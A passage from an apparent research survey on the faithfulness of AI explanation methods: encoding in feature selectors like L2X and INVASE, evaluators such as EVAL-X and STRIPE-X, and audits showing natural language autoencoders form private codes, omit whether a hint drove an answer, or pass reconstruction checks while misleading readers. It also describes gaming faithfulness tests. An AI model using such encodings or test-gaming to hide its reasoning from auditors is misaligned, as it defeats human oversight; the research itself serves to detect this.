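Labels can also be poor even when they come from the model's behaviour. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the word that mattered most to their own classifications. To make the labels, they blanked out each word in turn and chose the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They counted an explanation as faithful if removing the named word changed the answer. For one model judging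 the sentiment of short texts, training raised the share of faithful explanations from 12% to 30%. But only 34% of the labels passed the same check. Many of the rest presumably failed because no single word was decisive.

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, making the training labels out of date. For example, if a model originally followed a hint, its label says that removing the hint would change its answer. That label becomes wrong if the model ignores the hint after training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the model's explanations can still match its new behaviour. On new questions where the original and trained models differed in this way, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time.

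This worked only when training also discouraged the model from changing its ordinary answers, and it required reasonably good labels. When Guo and colleagues corrupted some of the labels, the effect held with 70% correct but collapsed at 60%. Replacing Qwen's labels with Llama's lowered the accuracy of Qwen's self-explanations from 88% to 69%. Researchers can meet these conditions for hints because they can remove a hint and observe the effect. They have no comparable way to produce thousands of mostly correct labels for a model's hidden motives. Li and colleagues say that people must always check self-explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

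## Explainers that hide the answer in the choice of features

An explainer can be bad even when its training labels are perfect. In the clearest example, researchers showed in 2021 that a popular method for training feature selectors could reach near-perfect scores with selections that explained nothing.

### How a selector and its partner train together

L2X trains its selector, which picks a fixed number of features, alongside a second network called the predictor. The predictor receives only those features, with everything else blanked out, and tries to predict the target model's output. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, introduced, works in much the same way but can select two features for one input and ten for another. Both methods train the two networks together to maximize

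$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x)}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0\big].$$

Here $s$ is a list of ones and zeros marking the selected features, $m(x,s)$ is the input with the rest hidden, and $q_{\text{pred}}$ is the probability the predictor gives to the correct output $y$. The last term is INVASE's penalty of $\lambda$ for each selected feature. L2X doesn't need it because the user fixes how many features are selected.

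The idea is that if the predictor can work out the answer from a few features, those features must be the important ones. Serra and Niepert (2022), in *L2xGNN*, applied the method to networks that classify graphs, such as the structures of chemical compounds. They called the selected parts "faithful by design" because the predictor uses nothing else. The predictor never receives the hidden values, but it can tell which features the selector picked, and the selector picked them after reading the whole input.

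### Recognizing a digit from one pixel

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST images of handwritten digits and let it select only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. The value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have classified the digit itself and passed the result to the predictor through the pixel's position.

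Suppose an image has four pixels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the first two determine its class: 00 is A, 01 is B, 10 is C and 11 is D. The other two pixels are noise. A correct explanation has to select pixels 1 and 2. But the selector could work out the class itself and then select pixel 1 for A, pixel 2 for B, pixel 3 for C and pixel 4 for D. Once the predictor has learned which position goes with which class, it is right every time.

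The code also scores better than the correct explanation, however small the penalty is, so training favours it. Both solutions predict perfectly, so the first term of the objective is log 1 = 0 for each, but the correct explanation loses $2\lambda$ for its two pixels while the code loses $\lambda$.

Jethani and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best-scoring solution never selects more than one feature. A selector that picks at most one of $D$ features has $D+1$ possible choices, including none, which is enough to give each class its own. More features can't improve a prediction that is already perfect, and each one adds to the penalty. Selections can also encode uncertain predictions. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, and each could stand for a different set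 of probabilities.

The result describes the best possible score, which training may not reach. In MNIST tests by Chen and colleagues, L2X selected four patches out of 49 to tell 3s from 8s, and many of the patches covered the parts where the two digits differ. Jethani and colleagues used the smallest number of features that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's. This choice favours the settings where a code helps most, though it seems a sensible way to get simple explanations.

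### Features that decide which other features matter

A selector can leave out an important feature even when every feature it selects is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin, a substance measured in the blood, indicates heart injury. If the troponin level is abnormal, the best evidence is a heart scan. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more useful.

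A good explanation would include troponin and whichever image mattered. But a selector can use the troponin level to choose the image, then select only that image. The predictor can infer the kind of case from this choice, so it predicts just as well, and the selector is penalized for one fewer feature. A doctor who read the explanation would not know that the blood test played any part. This omission is harder to notice than a stray pixel because the selected image is relevant.

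Jethani and colleagues tested for this with artificial data in which one of eleven features decided which of the others determined the label. Across three datasets, L2X selected the deciding feature for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%, though in theory neither should ever select it. The researchers think INVASE sometimes did because its training was incomplete, and L2X because it selects a fixed number of features, which left room for an extra one.

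### An evaluator that never learned the code

The remedy is to score the selections with an independent evaluator, a model that was never trained together with the explainer. GPT-4 was used this way when it simulated neurons from their labels, and so were the new probes that Dingeto fitted after training.

Jethani and colleagues call their evaluator EVAL-X. During training, a virtual coin toss determines whether each feature is shown or hidden, so the choice of features contains no information about the label, and EVAL-X can learn only from the features' values. Ideally, it learns the true probability of each label given any subset of the input. It receives the selector's choices only after training.

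In the four-pixel example, an ideal evaluator would give these probabilities to the correct class:

| Class | Pixel that the code selects | Predictor trained with the selector | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (00) | Pixel 1, value 0 | 100% | 50% |
| B (01) | Pixel 2, value 1 | 100% | 50% |
| C (10) | Pixel 3, noise | 100% | 25% |
| D (11) | Pixel 4, noise | 100% | 25% |

The evaluator's average is 37.5%. If the selector had picked pixels 1 and 2, it would have been 100%.

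Two simpler checks don't work as well. Chen and colleagues ran the target model on the selected words, with the rest blanked out, and for about 91% of film reviews its prediction matched the one it made from the full text. But the target model had never been trained on blanked-out reviews, so its output on them may not mean much. The other check is to train a new model on the selector's choices, but that model can learn the code just as the original predictor did.

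Jethani and colleagues also used random subsets to build a better selector, REAL-X, which learns to pick features that help a predictor trained on such subsets. REAL-X selected the deciding feature in the artificial data every time, but it also picked more irrelevant features than INVASE did. The table shows the results on handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
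|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing would achieve. In detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, every method was at least 73% accurate with its own predictor. With EVAL-X instead, accuracy fell to 54.0% for L2X and 52.3% for INVASE, not much better than guessing.

REAL-X's high score is less impressive than it looks, because its predictor and EVAL-X learn from the same data in the same way. REAL-X is therefore trained on nearly the same measure used to score it. The researchers also asked two radiologists to rank the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. The average rank (1 is best) was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. A jointly trained version of REAL-X averaged 2.29, which suggests that much of the difference came from joint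 training. But the radiologists judged whether the selections made medical sense, and a classifier may have used something else.

### Picking words that suit the verdict

An evaluator trained on random subsets of features can't decode an answer from the positions of the selected features. But a selector can still predict an answer first and then pick features whose values support it.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this deliberately with film reviews. They took a classifier's verdict and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that verdict in the training data. They used no other information about the classifier, so the selected words couldn't show how it had reached its decision. EVAL-X was still 83.7% accurate with ten words and 92.4% accurate with 100, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5%. With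 access to EVAL-X, they could search the review for a single word that produced the verdict they wanted.

People can be misled in the same way. Chen and colleagues showed people the ten words that L2X had selected from each review and asked them to guess the review's sentiment. Their guesses matched the classifier's prediction 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read whole reviews. A gap that small could be chance, but it is suspicious when part of an input predicts better than all of it. *Don't be fooled* (2023) reports this pattern for methods that pick features to explain a particular class, and concludes that the main cause was leaked information about the label, not errors in the evaluator.

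Hsia and colleagues also defeated two common tests that use the target model as its own evaluator. These tests measure how confident the model is when it receives only the selected words, and how much confidence it loses when they are removed. The researchers added a component that detected these incomplete reviews and adjusted the model's confidence to suit the test, without changing the model's predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews. With this component, randomly selected words got a combined score of 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the established method LIME without it.

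### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers all these cases. Suppose someone already knows the values of the selected features. If learning that the selector chose exactly those features changes the probability of the label, the explanation is encoding. In symbols, it is encoding if

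$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\neq q(y\mid x_v=a)$$

for selections that occur with more than zero probability. Here $v$ is the set of selected features, $a$ their values, and $E_v=1$ means that the selector chose $v$. In the four-pixel example, the value of pixel 3 leaves every class at 25%, but knowing that the selector chose pixel 3 raises class C to 100%. The troponin case qualifies too, since the choice of a heart scan reveals that the troponin level was abnormal.

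Puli and colleagues use the definition to grade evaluation methods. A method is a weak detector if it gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode, and a strong detector if it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

They compare the methods on an example with three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time, and if $c$ is 0, it matches $b$ 90% of the time. So $c$ corresponds to troponin. An encoding selector selects $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never selects $c$ itself.

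Two existing methods, ROAR and FRESH, remove the selected features and check whether the rest can still predict the label. Here the rest can't, so both methods give the encoding selector a perfect score, which means neither is even a weak detector.

EVAL-X does better. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label, so scores closer to zero are better. A selector that reveals $c$ together with the right bit scores −0.33, while the encoding selector, which hides $c$, scores −0.44. But if selectors may pick only one feature, none can score −0.33. The encoding selector then beats one that always picks $a$, which scores −0.61 and encodes nothing. EVAL-X is therefore a weak detector but not a strong one.

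This matters because people usually want short explanations. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a similar simulation, it left out the deciding feature on at least 80% of inputs. They also built an image task in which a patch of colour determined which of two cat or dog photographs set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the right photograph and left out the colour every time. Its success in 2021 had depended on being able to select several features.

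Their own method, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\phi,$$

where $\phi$ measures how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond their values. It is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode, and with a large enough $\alpha$ STRIPE-X is a strong detector. In practice, learned models estimate both terms, so their errors can affect the ranking.

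Strong detection may also be too strict for some uses. A selector that always picks the same irrelevant pixel isn't encoding, because its choice never varies. A strong detector has to rank it above a selector that correctly picks the heart scan but omits troponin, even though a doctor would probably find the scan more useful.

Encoding can occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short reviews and list all the words it had relied on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, and some ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which one applied. These explanations received a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, below −0.69, the lowest score an explanation that doesn't encode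 can get on this task.

### Selectors that cannot encode

Researchers can design selectors that cannot use codes, instead of detecting the codes afterwards. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, proved that the exact requirement is for the probability of a particular selection to depend only on the values of the features in it. If changing a hidden feature could change the selection, the selection could reveal something about that feature.

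Their method, SUWR, meets this condition by revealing features in stages. At the start, the selector has no information about the input, so the rule for choosing the first features is the same for every input. At each later stage, it can use only the features it has already revealed, and it can't hide them again. To use troponin to choose between the heart scan and the X-ray, it would first have to reveal troponin, which would then be part of the explanation.

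*Hide&Seek* (2026) replaces hidden features with random values. L2X and INVASE give them all the same fixed value, which makes the selected positions easy to spot. If the random values come from the right distribution, given the selected features, the method guarantees that nothing leaks. In the four-pixel example, the predictor would receive four ordinary-looking pixels and couldn't tell which one the selector had chosen. The guarantee is harder to achieve with photographs or text, because realistic replacements are hard to sample. If the replacements don't reflect how features depend on one another, a predictor could still learn to recognize the unnatural combinations.

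Preventing leaks doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) analyses graph networks that select part of their input as an explanation. Even under ideal conditions, these networks produce what the paper calls "trivial explanations", which are enough to reproduce the prediction but may not help a reader much. Researchers also have to choose how to measure faithfulness, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that three standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

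The definitions and proofs also apply only to explanations that select parts of an input. Puli and colleagues note that explanations written in ordinary language can encode predictions too, but leave detecting this to future work. This matters in practice for NLAs, whose verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, much as L2X's two networks are.

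## Whether rebuilding an activation shows that the text about it is true

Like L2X's one-pixel selections, an NLA's text could score well without giving a reader any true information. The text is also harder to judge than a set of pixels, because each explanation contains many claims but gets only one score. A mostly false text could get a good score because of a few informative claims. Researchers therefore have to find out which claims the score depends on and whether they are true.

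### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto audited a publicly released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out the specific claims in the NLA's explanations of web text, and another step replaced each claim with a different one while leaving the rest of the text alone. If an explanation said that a passage was about a trial in Boston, for example, the edited version might say Chicago. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from both versions. If $r(z)$ is the score for the original explanation and $r(z_{\neg c})$ the score after changing claim $c$, the reconstruction depends on the claim to the extent of

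$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c}).$$

The score $r$ measures how closely the direction of the rebuilt activation matches that of the original, on a scale where 0 is the average match with a wrong activation and 1 is a perfect match. It serves the same purpose as the FVE but is a different measure.

The explanations scored 0.84 on this scale, but of the 1,517 claims that Dingeto tested, only 2.1% (about 32) lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. The score would have been about as high if the other claims had been different, so a high score is hardly any evidence for them. They could still be true, since a true claim can also make no difference to the reconstruction.

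Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the test misses some claims that affect the reconstruction. In a control experiment, Dingeto added candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by reconstruction score. In only 28% of cases did this pick out a topic that the activation was known to contain. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 2.1/0.28, or 7.5%. The two tests differ, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that low sensitivity alone can't explain the result. Repetition may also hide the effects of some claims. The NLA's explanation of the carrot couplet mentioned a rabbit in nearly every paragraph, so changing one mention would leave the reconstructor with many others.

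The audit also depends on each edit changing exactly one claim. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor did this only 68% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text. These larger edits made the reconstruction appear to depend on about seven times as many claims. Dingeto used a different model for the reported figures, and 99% of its edits were valid.

Dingeto tried two versions of an obvious remedy, which is to reward the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. Both times the reward rose, but the audit results stayed the same. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Dingeto also found that someone who edits an explanation to raise its score can insert a false claim with very little penalty.

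### The gist and the details

If so few claims matter, something else in the text must account for the 0.84. Dingeto altered whole explanations to find out what.

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

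The content words together affect the score a great deal, although few of them matter individually. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the general subject and character of the text. Changing Boston to Chicago still leaves an explanation about a trial, which is apparently enough to rebuild most of the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a language model check whether the Opus 4.6 NLA's statements about its input were true. Statements about themes were true more often than statements about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were at least loosely related to the text. The researchers advise users to read explanations for their themes rather than rely on individual claims.

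They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. So the score is somewhat related to truth, but the differences were noisy within any single text, and the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims. This fits with Dingeto's audit. A tendency across thousands of claims can be real and still be too small to show whether a particular claim is true.

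Some details do reach the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve models that had each learned to conceal one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). Although the NLAs had trained on the original models, their explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Every hint these models give depends on the secret word, so it is probably much more prominent in their activations than a place name mentioned once in a web page.

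### False words that the reconstruction needs

A false claim can also matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto looked for such claims in the small networks trained on invented stories, where the facts of every story are recorded. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. An NLA trained in the standard way wrote a description of the activation from this story that scored 0.94. The table compares the description's claims with the facts and gives the drop in score when Dingeto changed each claim.

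| Detail | In the story | In the explanation | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The claim that Mia was carrying a mirror is false, but replacing the mirror with another object lowers the score by 0.11, so the reconstructor does use the word. It has presumably learned that the verbalizer tends to write "mirror" for activations of a certain kind, whatever object is in the story. The result for "paint" is stranger, because it mattered more than any other word in the explanation even though the activation can't contain the activity, which comes after the point where Dingeto took the activation. The name, which is the only true claim of the five, made almost no difference to the score.

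Dingeto found private codes of this sort in all five standard training runs, which covered two kinds of story. For the affected details, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

A false word might also matter for a harmless reason, such as being a natural approximation to the truth. Dingeto therefore replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on this verbalizer's explanations. For the details with codes, the share of claims that mattered fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%. True claims continued to matter, so the drop didn't happen just because the new reconstructor was less accurate; the false words had been useful only to the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave nearly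 the same result.

These stories probably make codes unusually easy to develop. The explanation always includes an activity, even though the activation contains nothing about one, so the pair can use that word as a signal. Dingeto found a similar pattern in an NLA for an ordinary version of Pythia-160M, trained on real text. When this NLA's explanations described a word as occurring in the recent text, the choice of word affected the reconstruction 29% of the time but was correct only 6% of the time. Dingeto measured this only with the jointly trained reconstructor, so some of these words may be mistakes rather than signals.

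The best evidence against private codes in larger NLAs is still that paraphrasing lowers the score only slightly, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Claude and Dingeto found for Qwen. But a paraphrase would preserve the mirror, so researchers have to change the reconstructor or compare the claims with the facts to detect that kind of code.

### Why no reconstruction score can guarantee a truthful text

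Denamganaï proved that this weakness applies to every score based on rebuilding activations from the verbalizer's own text. To see why, suppose the target model's activation is (1, 0) when the user is calm and (0, 1) when the user is angry, and an NLA can write only "calm" or "angry". The table describes two possible NLAs.

| User | Activation | NLA A writes | A rebuilds | NLA B writes | B rebuilds |
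|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | (1, 0) | "calm" | (1, 0) | "angry" | (1, 0) |
| Angry | (0, 1) | "angry" | (0, 1) | "calm" | (0, 1) |

Both NLAs rebuild every activation perfectly, so both have an FVE of 1, but people who read A's text are always right about the user and people who read B's text are always wrong.

The general argument works in the same way. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that rewrites each possible text as a different one and can be reversed. Apply it to everything the verbalizer $AV$ writes, and have the reconstructor $AR$ undo it before rebuilding. The two changes cancel:

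$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV.$$

The rebuilt activations are the same as before, so the reconstruction scores are also the same. But a reader who takes the rewritten text at face value will understand something different than they would from the original. No matter how high a score a developer requires, some NLA could meet it and still mislead its readers.

The proof shows what is possible but not how often real NLAs mislead people. The warm start and the KL penalty make it unlikely that an NLA would swap "calm" and "angry" throughout. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and readability could still rise together among the NLAs that training produces. If they do, the readability comes from parts of the training that the score doesn't measure. The starting point can also be bad. An NLA that began from deliberately implausible text later reached almost the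 same score as a standard one.

The proof also doesn't cover scores for text that the verbalizer didn't write, including Dingeto's edited claims and Anthropic's paraphrases. Those tests can show more about how the reconstructor uses words, but they don't measure what a reader learns.

### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï measured that directly, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The test used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the genre, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, it changed a user's "reality-shifting adventure" to a "time-traveling adventure". Another language model, the judge, had to pick out the true account using only the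 NLA's explanation as evidence.

In an easier version of the test, the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, so the judge only had to work out which conversation the explanation was about.

A judge can sometimes spot an edited account because it sounds odd, without using the evidence at all. Denamganaï measured this by giving the judge an explanation from the wrong conversation. If $s$ is the average share of false accounts that rank below the true one, and $s_0$ is the same share with the wrong explanation, the gain from the evidence is

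$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

For Qwen's explanations, $s$ was 0.615 and $s_0$ was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12% of the distance from the judge's starting score to a perfect score. The table gives the gains for each kind of evidence. For the last column, Denamganaï reworded the true account so that the judge couldn't recognize it by its phrasing.

| Evidence | Which conversation? | True or nearly true? | The same, reworded |
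|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen NLA's text | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Gemma NLA's text | 77% | 26% | 25% |
| Transcript of the conversation | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |

The explanations are good evidence of which conversation the model was processing but poor evidence of exactly what happened in it. The small gains are statistically significant, so the text contains some accurate detail, but a judge with the transcript gained at least three times as much. The transcript's result is near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only false accounts that a language model could reject after reading the transcript. Even so, a much smaller model that checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript, so the details were plain enough for a fairly simple model to find.

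Private codes could have explained these results, since the explanations may have contained the details in a form that only the reconstructor could use. To check, Denamganaï used a reconstructor as the judge. It turned the explanation and each candidate account into activations, then ranked the accounts by how close their activations were to the explanation's. On Qwen's explanations, Qwen's own reconstructor gained 17.8%, and Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, gained 18.1%. When Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

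Gemma's NLA was different. With the original wording, its own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more from its explanations than Qwen's reconstructor did, so Gemma's explainer and reconstructor do seem to share some conventions that Qwen's reconstructor misses. But Gemma's reconstructor still did badly. After the rewording it did worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï can't explain why. Private conventions may make some explanations harder to read, but they aren't the main reason that details are missing.

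Denamganaï suggests another reason but does not prove it. Two accounts that differ in one claim are almost the same text, so a reconstructor is likely to turn them into almost the same activation. Training then does little to favor the true one. This would also explain why so few of Dingeto's changes affected the score.

Reconstruction training can't be the whole cause, because explainers trained in other ways had the same difficulty. Denamganaï gave an activation oracle for Gemma the prompt "Describe this text", and the judge gained 19% from its answers, slightly less than from the NLA's. The oracle hadn't been trained on that prompt or on the layer the activations came from, so it might do better in normal use.

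### Missing from the activation or missing from the text

An explanation can lack a detail because the activation doesn't contain it, and then no verbalizer could report it correctly. Many details in Denamganaï's conversations seem to be missing from the activation. A probe fitted to predict a numerical summary of the transcript from the activation gained 17% with the original accounts and a statistically insignificant 5% with the reworded ones. When Denamganaï replaced the probe's prediction with the real summary, the gains were 81% and 60%. So the summary could distinguish most of the accounts, but the probe couldn't recover enough of it from the activation.

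Dingeto reached a similar conclusion about web text. After correcting for chance, probes recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time, and the gist about 18% of the time. Later layers helped only partly. Dingeto checked, for each of 316 false claims, whether the correct word was among the 50 that the target model's output stage ranked highest. It was there for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads, and for 10% at a layer near the end.

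Probes can miss information that the activation stores in a complicated form, so these figures don't prove that the details are absent. If the details are absent, omitting them is not a fault in the verbalizer, but making up others is.

In other cases the activation contains the information but the text leaves it out. In one of Dingeto's story settings, probes recovered some details 55% to 72% of the time, while the NLA's text gave them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

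A more important example is whether a hint caused a model's answer, which an auditor can't look up in the transcript. Denamganaï asked Qwen and Gemma multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a professor's opinion or a grading function that revealed the expected answer. In one case, Qwen answered B without a hint and D when the professor favoured D, so the hint had caused the answer. In the matching control, the professor favoured B and Qwen still answered B. The two prompts look alike, so an auditor needs the run without a hint to tell which answer depended on it.

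A probe could distinguish the two situations just before the model wrote its answer. On general exam questions, it ranked a random pair correctly 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. Denamganaï collected 465 explanations for Qwen and 630 for Gemma at that position, and none of them mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No judge that relied on the explanations gained more than 8%.

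A probe could do well here by detecting that the hinted option was wrong, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints usually pointed to a correct one. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test on questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, where this shortcut would not help. The probe was right for 84% of pairs, although only 14 questions remained and the uncertainty was large. The probe may also be detecting a conflict between the hint and the answer the model would otherwise have given, which is slightly different from detecting that the model followed the hint. Either signal would be useful to an auditor, and the explanations contained neither. Denamganaï chose the best-performing of nine positions for the probe, so the probe's accuracy for Qwen is probably somewhat overstated.

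The remedy for an omission depends on where the missing information is. If it is in another layer, the verbalizer needs more input. Bazzani and Mossing found that their standard NLA revealed six of the secret words more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on. An NLA they trained to read 28 layers at once recovered those words more often. If the information is already in the activation but the text leaves it out, extra layers may not help, and the training has to reward the verbalizer for stating it.

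In their own hint test, Bazzani and Mossing took the activations at the hint itself, a black square, and suspected that they contained little about the hint's effect. Denamganaï fitted a probe at the end of the hint, and it did little or no better than guessing for Qwen. Both findings could therefore be right, because the activation at the hint may contain almost nothing about whether the model will follow it, while the activation just before the answer contains that information and the NLA doesn't report it.

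## Whether the explainer reads the model or guesses from the text

In Denamganaï's hint test, the NLAs left out something that an auditor could not have found in the transcript. Much of what verbalizers report is already in the transcript, and a correct answer may come from text inversion and the verbalizer's general knowledge. Researchers check for this with a text-only baseline, a model that sees the same text but has no access to the target model's activations. If the baseline does as well as the verbalizer, the test can't show that the verbalizer read anything beyond the text.

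### A model that saw only the text

Li and colleagues applied this check to two early verbalizers. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained models to explain themselves.) One, LIT, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and it receives the activations from every position in the input. Its training data was later reused to train activation oracles. The other, Patchscopes, needs no training. It inserts a single activation into an ordinary language model at the end of a phrase like "The official currency of", and the model completes the sentence.

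The benchmark came from earlier work on both methods. In one kind of question, the target model reads a few words that mention a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. In others, it has to name the country a dish comes from, the sport an athlete plays or the company that made a product. The text-only baseline was the same language model with the text and the question in its prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question.

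| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The Patchscopes scores are unstable. When the researchers ran the Llama evaluations one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose to 0.49, which is still well below the baseline. LIT and the baseline have equal averages but differ on some tasks. With Llama, LIT was better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming a dish's country (0.45 against 0.58).

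These results show that the benchmark doesn't test whether LIT uses what the target model knows, because any model that knows the currency of the United States can answer from the text.

### Recovering the input from activations

LIT never received the text, so Li and colleagues next tested whether it could have recovered the text from the activations. They trained separate models for this on up to 8.8 million web passages and tested them on the benchmark's inputs. They compared the recovered text with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences two texts share.

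The reconstructions were nearly word for word when made with the activations from every position, with a BLEU of 95. With a single activation, the best model scored only 13. Its reconstructions had the right structure but the wrong details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

The researchers then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the benchmark questions. With the reconstructions from all the activations, it averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With those from a single activation, it averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes inserted its activation at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and was marked correct if any attempt contained the right answer. When the researchers limited Patchscopes to one layer, it averaged about 0.10.

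This doesn't prove that verbalizers work by reconstructing the input. Activations must contain information about the input for the target model to process it, so it isn't surprising that the input can be recovered from them. Li and colleagues call reconstruction only a "viable alternative explanation" for the verbalizers' success. That explanation is much more plausible for a method that reads every position than for one that reads a single activation, because a single activation often lacks the names and dates that a question depends on.

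*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text recovery an explicit first step. One model reconstructs the input from a single activation without seeing any question. A second model, which never receives the activation, answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a user can check whether the reconstruction lacked the information needed to answer correctly.

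They first trained the reconstructing model to reproduce the source text, then rewarded it for reconstructions that preserved the gist, the details and the proper names and numbers. On short texts processed by Llama 3.1 8B, the two-step method scored 0.61 out of 1 on questions about gist and detail, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.49 for the best existing verbalizer. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because the language model that graded the test also supplied the rewards during training. Even so, recovering the text is enough to compete with question-answering verbalizers on questions about the input. The method is trained to recover the input text, so it isn't designed to reveal what the target model concluded from that text.

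### Teaching the two models different facts

A verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target model and so contains the same knowledge. A correct answer could therefore come from the target model or from the verbalizer itself. Li and colleagues distinguished these two sources by giving the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacked.

1. They invented 72 people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The details suited the names. Mohammad Aziz, for instance, came from Pakistan and liked cricket.
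2. They made a second version by shuffling the details, so that Mohammad Aziz now came from France and liked skiing. In a third version even the names and countries were invented, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria.
3. For each version, language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews per person. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the target model on them and kept them from the verbalizers.
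4. They checked that the target model had learned the invented version. Depending on the kind of detail, it produced 50% to 92% of the correct tokens, while an untrained copy produced none.
5. The target model then read "My name is" and a person's name, and the verbalizer had to supply each detail from the resulting activations.
6. For the shuffled version, they compared the answers both with what the target model had been taught and with the original details that suited the names.

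When the details suited the names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only baseline. The other versions weaken this evidence that LIT was reading the target model's knowledge. When the target model had learned the shuffled details, LIT named the country the model had been taught only 3% of the time and the country that suited the name 94% of the time. With invented people, neither verbalizer got any details right.

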